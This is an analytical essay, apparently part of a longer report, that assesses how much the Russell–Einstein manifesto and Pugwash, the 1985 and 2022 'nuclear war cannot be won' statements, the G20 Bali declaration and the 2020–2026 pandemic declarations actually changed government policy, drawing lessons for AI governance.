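The participants themselves make the boldest claims. British Pugwash (2025) writes that the conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for the treaty and for agreements on anti-ballistic missiles, nuclear proliferation, and biological and chemical weapons. When Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, Sejersted, the chairman of the Norwegian Nobel Committee, was more careful, saying in *Award ceremony speech* that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in the 1963 treaty and several later ones. His caution is notable because a prize-giver has every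 reason to be generous. The official citation, the committee's *Press release* (1995), does not mention any treaty.

Karnofsky, writing for a funder of philanthropic research, reports that some negotiators also credited Pugwash directly. Their testimony is stronger evidence than the organisation's own because they were giving away some of the credit for their work. But Karnofsky admits that he had not seen a highly detailed case for Pugwash's impact.

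The best evidence is a top-secret letter. By 1962 the two superpowers had been arguing for years about how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting that year, scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record tremors with nobody present. In the autumn Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that he was "inclined to agree with you" that the recent conference had produced interesting suggestions. Khrushchev had evidently praised them first. (British Pugwash attributes the idea to American and Russian scientists, while Kennedy singled out two Britons, Edward Bullard and William Penney.)

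This is very strong uptake, because the two leaders were discussing a specific proposal, they named its source, and neither could have been trying to please the scientists in public. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the proposed automatic stations to suit Kennedy.

The proposal is weak support for Pugwash's claim because it concerned underground tests, which the treaty does not cover. Kennedy still wanted some inspections to supplement the boxes. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the Soviet side would accept two or three inspections a year, while the Americans had wanted eight to ten and Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five. The two sides never agreed on a number, so they settled for a ban on the other three kinds of test, where Kennedy's letter said their approaches already agreed. The scientists' best-documented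 contribution was therefore to a comprehensive treaty that the negotiators gave up on. It may have helped to keep the two sides talking, but the letter does not show that.

### Other reasons for the treaty

Public alarm about fallout began before the manifesto. In March 1954 the American "Castle Bravo" test at Bikini exploded with about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. One of the crew died. That May, President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that a moratorium on testing would put the Russians in a difficult position. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained. The manifesto cannot have given Eisenhower the idea of a moratorium, because Russell's press conference was fourteen months later.

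The alarm grew as testing continued. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and in 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in American wheat and milk, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In a talk published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel argued that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and gave the test ban as an example. If he is right, the private conferences depended on a public movement they had not created.

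Public alarm and scientific influence partly overlap as explanations, though, because scientists had helped to cause the alarm by disputing official assurances that fallout was harmless. The manifesto was only a small part of that effort.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and gave them a reason to cooperate. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that with Cuba settled they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. Kennedy also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China from getting them, or at least isolate it. The Soviet government worried about a West German bomb. Neither government had to give up very much, since both could go on testing underground.

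Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner, provided another unofficial channel besides Pugwash, carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963. Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023) credits him with persuading Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963, and with writing part of it. Khrushchev liked the speech, and serious talks began in Moscow the next month. Pietrobon (2016) considers Cousins's role important and overlooked, but acknowledges that he played "only a small part".

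The United States had proposed a ban limited to the same three environments in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. The Cuban crisis, his quarrel with China and Kennedy's speech all seem to explain his change of mind better than a Pugwash conference on seismographs does. Some partial ban would probably have followed without Pugwash, though perhaps later.

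### Later treaties and larger arsenals

The case that Pugwash influenced policy may be stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Stix and Maas used as a model for AI policy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista highlights Pugwash's role in preparing that treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Kraft and colleagues call his book on the Soviet side the seminal work on Pugwash. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. He may have said this partly out of politeness, but some of his advisers had attended the conferences.

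*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many of the things that make unofficial talks possible also affect how a conflict turns out. The relaxation of Soviet politics after Stalin's death in 1953, for example, allowed Soviet scientists to travel to Nova Scotia and also made their government readier to negotiate. A treaty might therefore follow a conference even if the conference contributed little to it. The post also chose Pugwash in a search for the biggest successes, so even a favourable verdict would be weak evidence of what an ordinary group of worried scientists can expect.

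Meanwhile, the danger the signers had warned about grew. The United States had about 2,400 nuclear warheads in 1955, about 28,000 in the year of the test ban and about 31,000 at its peak in 1967. The Soviet arsenal kept growing after that, and the world total passed 60,000 in the mid-1980s. Burr and Montford think the test ban helped the superpowers develop new weapons because it made underground testing routine. The ban still succeeded for public health because the countries that had done nearly all the atmospheric testing stopped (step 5), although France and China tested in the atmosphere after it.

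### The manifesto and the organisation

Historians who have worked in the Pugwash archives are cautious about the organisation's influence. Kraft and colleagues say that it "arguably" affected the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, but only that it "may" have affected policy directly. Participants preferred to discuss anything sensitive in person or by telephone, and many government files remain classified, so important influence could have left no record that historians can read. Kraft and Sachse suggest treating the organisation's long life as a sign of its usefulness. That seems too generous, because committees can continue for decades after they stop being useful. Governments began to send their own advisers, which is better evidence that Pugwash was useful.

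The manifesto's influence on governments was even more indirect. The Nobel citation credits it with laying the foundations for the conferences and does not mention its resolution. Somebody had to call for an independent meeting about nuclear weapons, and the manifesto did. Scientists from East and West might have met without it, since Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme brought them together in Geneva in 1955, but that was an official conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

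Einstein's signature probably won the manifesto most of its publicity, but Rotblat, the most junior of the eleven signers, mattered most in the end because he ran the organisation that followed. He served as secretary and then secretary general until 1973, on what he called a "shoestring" budget. In 1964 the American branch had an income of $21,000. The case supports the narrow claim that an expert warning can have some influence on governments if it leads to an organisation that brings them usable proposals for years afterwards. It gives little reason to expect the same from a warning whose signers go back to their ordinary jobs.

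The organisation is still active, but several of the treaties have ended. In April 2026 Pugwash (2026) published briefs for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its leaders noted that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty collapsed in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

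## The 1985 sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won, and its repetition in 2022

The Russell–Einstein signers wanted governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. Thirty years later, at a summit in Geneva in November 1985, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France adopted the same sentence in January 2022. Within six years of the Geneva summit, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed two treaties that cut their arsenals deeply. Russia had invaded Ukraine and was making nuclear threats within eight weeks of the 2022 statement. The sentence was the same both times, so its wording can't explain why the outcomes differed.

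### From a radio address to Geneva

Reagan had used the sentence in a radio address on 17 April 1982, according to the text published by the Reagan Library (1982). He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." He then rejected the freeze on both superpowers' arsenals that many of them wanted. He argued that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage and that the United States had to modernise its weapons.

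Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* presents the address as part of a dramatic change in the administration's rhetoric under pressure from the antinuclear movement. The timing supports him, since *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes how, from that spring, the White House used a special interdepartmental group to counter the freeze campaign's influence on public opinion. The sentence was therefore at first close to the symbolic reassurance Edelman described. Six weeks after the address, the *New York Times* reported that new Pentagon guidance told the armed forces to prepare to "prevail" in a long nuclear war.

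Reagan kept using the sentence, including in his State of the Union address of January 1984, where he directed it at the Soviet people. It is less clear how it got into the Geneva statement. The National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) says that nobody had drafted a final statement. But the Los Angeles Times' *Guidelines on Arms Sought Before Summit* reported that the two governments were trying to write a joint text on arms, and the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985* lists a memo about a Soviet draft communiqué. There were probably drafts, but none that the two governments had agreed on.

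On the last evening, Gorbachev said he had told his staff to resolve the remaining differences. Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry then negotiated until about six in the morning. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that no formal record of their talks has been found, so it is unclear from the official papers which side proposed the sentence. The words were Reagan's, but the National Security Archive counts them among what Gorbachev obtained.

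The sentence was a small part of what Reagan and Gorbachev agreed. In the full text, published by the Reagan Library (1985), they also said they would not seek military superiority. They agreed to speed up their arms talks, and they endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms and the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. They accepted invitations to visit each other's countries and asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up. Most of these items had no deadline, but officials could start work on them the next day.

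Reagan and Gorbachev disagreed about what the sentence implied for their main dispute, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Reagan saw SDI as a way to make nuclear weapons unnecessary, while Gorbachev feared it would put offensive weapons in space. Each could believe that a nuclear war must never be fought and still conclude that the other was wrong about SDI.

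### What the arms treaties owed to the sentence

After Geneva, the arms talks "floundered", according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*. Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000, and later suggested another meeting to break the deadlock. At Reykjavik that October, he and Reagan exchanged proposals to eliminate all their ballistic missiles. They left without an agreement because they could not settle whether to confine SDI research to the laboratory.

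In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and he and Reagan signed one in December. It banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* used the Geneva sentence as its headline for the text the two leaders issued that week. The leaders also told their negotiators to finish a treaty halving strategic weapons, preferably in time to sign it in the first half of 1988, but that treaty, START I, was not signed until July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as its rules counted them, on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

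Some people give the Geneva statement much of the credit for the arms control that followed. The European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* says that it "paved the way for vital arms control treaties" and that these "simple words" helped to deliver concrete results. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that the sentence was a big statement and started the reduction in nuclear weapons. The Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020) calls the whole joint statement an important milestone on the way to ending the Cold War.

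Shultz's opinion carries some weight because he was there, but he was also praising his own work. If by "the start" he meant the start of negotiations, he was wrong. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, recounts that Reagan wrote to Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, in November 1984 as Shultz prepared to relaunch talks. The talks opened in March 1985, eight months before the summit. The main aim of the 1987 treaty, eliminating intermediate-range missiles, was older still. Reagan said American negotiators wanted this in the same 1982 radio address in which he used the sentence.

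Gorbachev also had his own reasons to want fewer weapons. In September 1985 American intelligence analysts described the Soviet economy as dire and expected him to show that he was willing to spend less on defence. He was bringing in officials who shared his views, including a new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The State Department's historians conclude that he was willing to compromise on arms when this helped his wider reforms. Economic strain can't be the whole explanation, since earlier Soviet leaders had also presided over a weak economy and kept building missiles. But his commitment to reform and his economic reasons to compromise together explain the concession of February 1987 much better than the sentence he had agreed to fifteen months earlier.

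The National Security Archive's historians think the summit mattered mainly because Reagan and Gorbachev learned about each other. Gorbachev realised that SDI came from Reagan's personal horror of nuclear war, and Reagan sensed that Gorbachev was sincere about deep cuts. They could have learned this without issuing a statement.

The sentence's usefulness to Gorbachev at home is easier to document. He had gone to Geneva hoping for concessions on SDI and the unratified SALT II arms treaty, and he got none. When he returned, he repeatedly emphasised the sentence and played down the disagreement over space weapons. It gave him a success to report, which must have made it easier to continue a policy that had so far brought him little. Reagan needed the sentence less, because he had conceded nothing on SDI and the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Scores Clear Victory as Soviets OK Acceleration of Arms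 Talks* presented the faster talks as his achievement. But according to Shultz, Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had tried to sabotage the meeting, so Reagan too had colleagues who would have welcomed a failure.

On the five-step scale, the two treaties were binding rules (step 4), and the destruction of the missiles was changed conduct (step 5). The sentence probably helped continue a negotiation that might otherwise have lost support in Moscow. The treaties would most likely have followed without it if the two leaders had still met and agreed to continue the talks.

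### Five leaders repeat the sentence

President Joe Biden and President Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021, also in Geneva. On 3 January 2022 they issued it again with the leaders of China, Britain and France. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises these five countries as nuclear-weapon states and obliges them to pursue disarmament. A conference to review the treaty had been due to open the next day, but the pandemic forced its postponement. The statement would have given the five something to show the other members.

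Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, welcomed the 2022 joint statement as the first time all five nuclear-weapon states had affirmed the principle together. They added that the leaders now had to instruct their governments to follow it up. The joint statement contained no such instructions. In the text, reprinted by Gittings (2022) in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, the leaders reaffirmed that they were not targeting their weapons at each other and said they intended to strengthen their safeguards against unauthorised use. They did not set a target for cutting weapons, open a negotiation or arrange to meet.

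Russia already had a large army on Ukraine's borders. When it invaded on 24 February, Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he put his nuclear forces on higher alert. In August he told the postponed NPT conference that a nuclear war could have no winners and that nobody should ever start one. In September, as his army retreated in north-eastern Ukraine, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff.

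Putin may not have seen any contradiction. His threats were meant to keep the United States and its allies out of the war, and they worked better the more firmly Western leaders believed that a nuclear war could not be won. The sentence also does little to rule out the nuclear attack people feared most that autumn, a small strike on a country that could not retaliate. Bunn (2026) notes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that leaders might believe a limited use of nuclear weapons could save them from a devastating defeat while deterring any further response. A leader who believed this could tell himself he was preventing a nuclear war.

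The repetition did give Russia's critics something to quote. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France called on Russia to recommit to the principles of the January statement in words and deeds. Dissidents had used the Helsinki Final Act in a similar way, but that text was much more useful to them because it contained specific rights that Moscow had promised to respect. Putin had repeated the January sentence on the same day as the three countries' call, so the critics' best argument was that his threats violated its spirit.

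The same words were more useful in 1985 partly because they addressed what the two sides feared about each other. Each suspected that the other hoped to win a nuclear war, and Gorbachev had been in power for only eight months, so the Americans were still working out what he wanted. They learned a little from a new leader's public denial, even though it was easy to make. By 2022 Putin had led Russia for most of two decades and had affirmed the sentence the previous June. The other four signatories learned almost nothing new from his signature, and their dispute with him was about Ukraine and NATO, which the statement did not mention.

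The leaders of 1985 also wanted many of the same things. Both thought they had too many weapons, and their negotiators were already working on cuts in Geneva. Biden and Putin had also started talks on nuclear stability in 2021, so talks can't be the whole difference. But Putin evidently wanted control of Ukraine more than the talks, which the United States suspended after the invasion. A year later Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons.

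### The G20 and the threat of nuclear use

On 16 November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, issued a declaration in Bali with a sentence as short as the Geneva one: "The use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." Unlike the Geneva sentence, this one covered the threats Putin had been making. Russia accepted the declaration, although other passages recorded that most members condemned the war.

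It also came from countries whose opinion mattered more to Putin. China and India were buying much of the oil that Western countries had stopped buying. In September Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, told Putin in public that this was not an era of war, and the Bali declaration clearly took up his line, in almost the same words. On 4 November Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, said during a visit by the German chancellor that the world should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

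That autumn, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, according to Bunn. He did not use them, and American officials have given China and India some of the credit. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in December 2022 that Xi's and Modi's concerns were having an impact on the Russians. In an interview published in January 2025, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had reason to believe that China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons. Both men had access to intelligence, but praising China was also a way to encourage it to keep restraining Russia. Blinken had less reason to flatter Beijing because he was about to leave office.

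The dates weaken the case that the Bali sentence reduced the danger. On 27 October, eight days before Xi's public remark and nearly three weeks before the declaration, Putin said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. China or India could have pressed him privately before then, but the timing suggests that the worst of the danger had passed before the G20 leaders met.

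Other things may also have restrained him. The United States had privately warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and a small nuclear weapon might have been of little use against scattered Ukrainian units. Above all, the situation described in the American estimate never fully arose, because Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson across the Dnipro river in good order, a few days before the Bali summit, and the Ukrainian army did not follow them towards Crimea.

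Russia's nuclear threats also continued after the declaration. In March 2023 Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and added that nuclear powers should not station their weapons abroad. Four days later Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. In November 2024 he approved a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use them. If China had threatened to punish Russia for making nuclear threats, Putin does not seem to have taken this very seriously. China may have cared only about actual use, which would be consistent with both Blinken's account and the threats.

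Chinese and Indian pressure probably made nuclear use somewhat less attractive to Putin. The declaration was mostly a public record of that pressure, and it may have helped mainly by showing Moscow that its largest customers would side with the West on nuclear use. That was useful common knowledge, and it came from a sentence with no deadline, budget or inspector. But no Russian official has said that the declaration influenced a decision.

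### The sentence after New START

New START expired in February 2026. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), Russia had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year, and Russia and China urged the United States to consider the offer at the NPT review conference that spring. The United States wanted talks that included China, but China said it had no interest in them.

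The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran's nuclear programme. But the drafts show how the nuclear powers treated the Geneva sentence. According to United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft kept it and lost many of the firmer passages around it:

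- a reference to a successor to New START
- language on not using nuclear weapons first
- criticism of countries that were modernising and expanding their arsenals
- a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove passages that would have committed them to specific actions. These governments could agree on little else that month. The American delegate said afterwards that his government had been prepared to accept the final version. So the sentence still has support, but partly because a government can affirm it without giving up any warheads. The conference did not adopt the draft, so its members did not formally reaffirm the sentence in 2026. Khotcholava (2026) observes in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that the disagreements remained six months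 later.

American planning is also becoming less consistent with the sentence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was revising its guidance to emphasise tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". The revision may also put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, a mission that has long driven arms races, so it could make a large war less likely but a small one easier to start. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said the purpose was "deterrence first and foremost". An official who believes the purpose is deterrence can affirm the sentence while planning limited strikes, much as Reagan's administration did in the spring of 1982.

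## Pandemic declarations from 2020 to 2026

Pandemics are the other danger that the signers of the 2023 statement compared with AI. By then, COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had ended its emergency declaration less than four weeks earlier. No government could dismiss the danger as speculation, so if declarations can change what governments do, pandemic declarations should have done so. International bodies and national leaders issued three prominent statements: an emergency declaration in January 2020, a call for a treaty in March 2021 and a United Nations declaration in September 2023.

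### The alarm of 30 January 2020

On 30 January 2020 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general of the WHO, declared the new coronavirus a "public health emergency of international concern". The term comes from the International Health Regulations, which legally bind 196 states. The director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and hears from the affected country before deciding. *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO member states had asked for, calls such a declaration the loudest alarm a director-general can sound.

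The committee had been split a week earlier and had advised against a declaration. When it met again, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and there were 83 cases in 18 other countries, according to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020). The committee thought it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing.

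The regulations did not require any government to do these things, because the recommendations that accompany an emergency declaration are only advice. Governments were legally required to share information with the WHO. The committee recommended no travel or trade restrictions, and governments that significantly disrupted international traffic had to send the WHO a justification within 48 hours. The binding rules therefore put more pressure on a government that wanted to close its border than on one that wanted to do nothing. The panel concluded that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

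Most governments did little for weeks. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that a strikingly large number of countries took concerted action only in March, when many had widespread cases or filling hospitals. On 11 March, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries, the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. Much of the serious action came after that, although the word had no legal meaning under the regulations. The word may have helped prompt governments to act, but filling hospitals are a better explanation for why they did.

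The United States responded quickly, announcing on 31 January that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. This was close to the opposite of the committee's advice, so although the declaration may have hastened the decision, it evidently did not determine its content.

The panel gave two reasons for the lost month: governments did not fully understand the threat or know how to respond, and waiting looked cheaper than acting before anyone knew how bad the disease would be. The second reason would apply to almost any warning about an uncertain danger. The panel acknowledged it was judging with hindsight, but the experts on the committee had recommended testing and tracing at the time.

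The panel also studied 28 countries in detail. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam tried aggressively to contain the virus, and countries that acted early generally did much better. Many Asian governments had set up clear chains of command after the SARS epidemic of 2003, so they had people ready to respond. SARS had barely reached New Zealand, so experience with it was not essential. The panel chose the 28 countries partly because their death rates were very low, very high or middling, so they are a poor sample for measuring how much early action helped.

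The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a nonprofit that funds vaccine research, began sponsoring vaccine candidates as early as 20 January 2020, ten days before the declaration, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. It had existed since 2017 and already had money and a list of diseases to prepare for.

In 2024, WHO member states amended the regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments are binding (step 4 on the five-step scale) and took effect for most countries in September 2025. The new level may help with one problem the panel found, that many people did not realise the January declaration was already the highest alert. But a government that thinks it is better off waiting can ignore the new alert too.

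### The leaders' call for a treaty

On 30 March 2021, 24 heads of state and government published a joint article with Tedros and Charles Michel, the president of the European Council. In *COVID-19 shows why united action is needed* (Michel and Ghebreyesus, 2021), they wrote that nations should work towards "a new international treaty for pandemic preparedness and response". The signers included Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron, Boris Johnson and Cyril Ramaphosa. The leaders of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan did not sign.

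The article set no deadline and left the treaty's obligations almost entirely open, but it did specify the kind of action the signers wanted. They could pursue it because their governments had votes in the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body. On 1 December 2021, eight months after the article, a special session of the Assembly agreed to set up a negotiating body (step 3).

Michel had proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020, before the article appeared, and the Independent Panel also recommended a convention in May 2021. The pandemic was still killing thousands of people a day, which gave every government a reason to be seen negotiating. The article probably helped by showing the other members that two dozen governments would support a treaty. The talks would most likely have started without it, perhaps somewhat later.

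Reaching an agreement took much longer. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that the United States took no part in the final negotiations. In the Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), researchers in Geneva welcomed the adoption as a sign that "multilateralism remains alive", but warned that many steps remained.

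The largest of these is an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which the negotiators had put off. Under it, a country that found a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return countries would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. Poorer countries have good reason to want that share set out in writing. By April 2023, 75% of people in high-income economies were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 27% in low-income ones. Richer countries want the samples, but several are wary of terms that would bind their drug companies.

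The leaders had promised "universal and equitable access" to vaccines in 2021, wording that governments on both sides of this dispute could support. They disagreed later, when negotiators had to decide how many doses a company would hand over and on what terms. Stix and Maas warned that AI agreements can break down in this way, and the pandemic treaty is a good example, even though the governments behind it all wanted a treaty.

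The Assembly was supposed to approve the annex in May 2026. On 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reported that all members supported an extension. In September the talks still had not settled what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

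News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that after two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both access and benefits, though a diplomat in the middle of a negotiation has reasons to sound hopeful. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target.

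Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to come into force. As of December 2026, more than five and a half years after the leaders' article, it therefore does not bind any country.

The agreement would place fairly modest obligations on its parties. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Why Multilateralism Needs More Solidarity* points out that it would be the first international agreement to oblige countries to work toward making medical products in more places, though a country could do that for a long time without succeeding. The benefit-sharing terms are firmer. Manufacturers that take part would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments as they made them, at least half of it as a donation. But the agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or any other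 national measure. A government could probably still wait and see, as most did in February 2020, without breaking the agreement.

### The UN declaration of 2023

Governments have also made a promise about pandemics similar to the one the 2023 statement on AI asked for. On 20 September 2023, a week after von der Leyen read that statement to the European Parliament, a high-level UN meeting approved the UN General Assembly's *Political Declaration of the United Nations General Assembly High-level Meeting* (2023). In it, governments resolved to "prioritize pandemic prevention, preparedness and response in national priorities, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" weaken the promise, as they also do in the Bletchley Declaration, issued six weeks later.

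The declaration has 78 paragraphs but contains very few operational commitments. Governments recalled that preparing for health emergencies would require about $30 billion a year, including $10 billion in new external financing, but did not say who would provide the new money. The only outcome with a date in their call to action was universal access to sexual and reproductive health care by 2030, which was already a UN development goal. To follow up, they asked the secretary-general for a report and agreed to meet again in 2026.

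Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who had co-chaired the Independent Panel, said the declaration contained "only one firm commitment", which was to hold the next meeting (Associated Press, *Former New Zealand prime minister and pandemic prep leader says we're unprepared*, 2023). Her disappointment is unsurprising, since she did not get the global council on health threats she had wanted, but her count is about right. The health lawyer Lawrence Gostin called the declaration "aspirational, even empty" on hard commitments, funding and action (O'Neill Institute, 2023). Other critics found it "particularly devoid of financial commitments", according to Health Policy Watch's *Experts Express Frustration at UN Declarations on Pandemics*.

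Most leaders sent their health ministers instead. Clark thought this was partly why the discussion stayed so narrow, even though the pandemic had also damaged schools, trade and public finances. Health ministers also usually can't commit the treasury to spending.

The declaration had defenders. Carolyn Reynolds of the Pandemic Action Network, a coalition that campaigns on preparedness, saw it as a sign that heads of state now recognised pandemics as existential threats (Fletcher, 2023, *UN High Level Meeting Approves ‘Historic’ but Non-Binding Declaration*). The word "existential" does not appear in the text, however, and her network also called the declaration a missed opportunity. Tedros hoped it would energise the treaty negotiators in Geneva, but they missed their deadline eight months later. The declaration may still have kept some governments in the negotiations, but it did not noticeably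 speed up the talks.

In Health Policy Watch's *UN Draft Pandemic Declaration Offers Little Hope for Global Preparedness*, Suerie Moon, a professor of global health in Geneva, said the draft had kicked the ball "squarely back to WHO". The same governments were negotiating in New York and Geneva, but in New York they could endorse the Geneva negotiations without conceding anything in them, which is a different problem from vagueness.

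Governments did keep their one firm commitment, to hold a review meeting. *Scope, modalities, format and organization of the high-level meeting* (UN General Assembly, 2025) set out the arrangements, and the meeting took place on 25 September 2026, four days after national leaders launched the Call for Control of AI. In the draft declaration for the meeting (UN General Assembly, 2026), governments recognised some progress since 2023 but remained concerned that the world was "still insufficiently prepared".

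Governments could not adopt even this declaration by consensus. The American delegate objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its references to the unfinished annex (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against (Global Issues, 2026, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*).

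Several countries that let the text pass also recorded reservations. The European Union insisted that any transfer of technology be voluntary. Italy stressed that the references to financing and intellectual property were non-binding. India said the declaration must not prejudge the talks on the annex. These governments seem to have feared rhetorical entrapment, in which others would quote the text against them in Geneva. The same fear gives governments a reason to keep such texts vague.

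### Money and readiness

The main new source of money is the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, which makes grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. The fund opened in 2022, so the 2023 declaration, in which governments only welcomed it, cannot have caused it. It grew out of a 2021 report by a panel of financial and health experts that the G20 had set up. The panel estimated that the world needed another $15 billion a year and proposed a fund to raise $10 billion of it.

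The same panel reconvened and wrote in *Closing the Deal* (HLIP, 2025) that its earlier report had led directly to the fund. The panel was judging its own influence, but the claim is plausible because the G20 had commissioned the report and then asked for the fund. A recommendation that specified a sum and a mechanism seems to have achieved more here than the longer declaration by all the UN's members.

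It still achieved only a small part of what the panel had asked for. The fund launched with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*, and had about $2 billion when governments approved the 2023 declaration. Its organisers then sought another $2 billion and had $982 million after the main pledging event, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion in total (Pandemic Fund, 2026). So the fund raised more in the year or so before the declaration than in almost three years after it. The declaration did not prevent this slowdown, which was probably caused by fading memories of COVID-19 and shrinking aid budgets.

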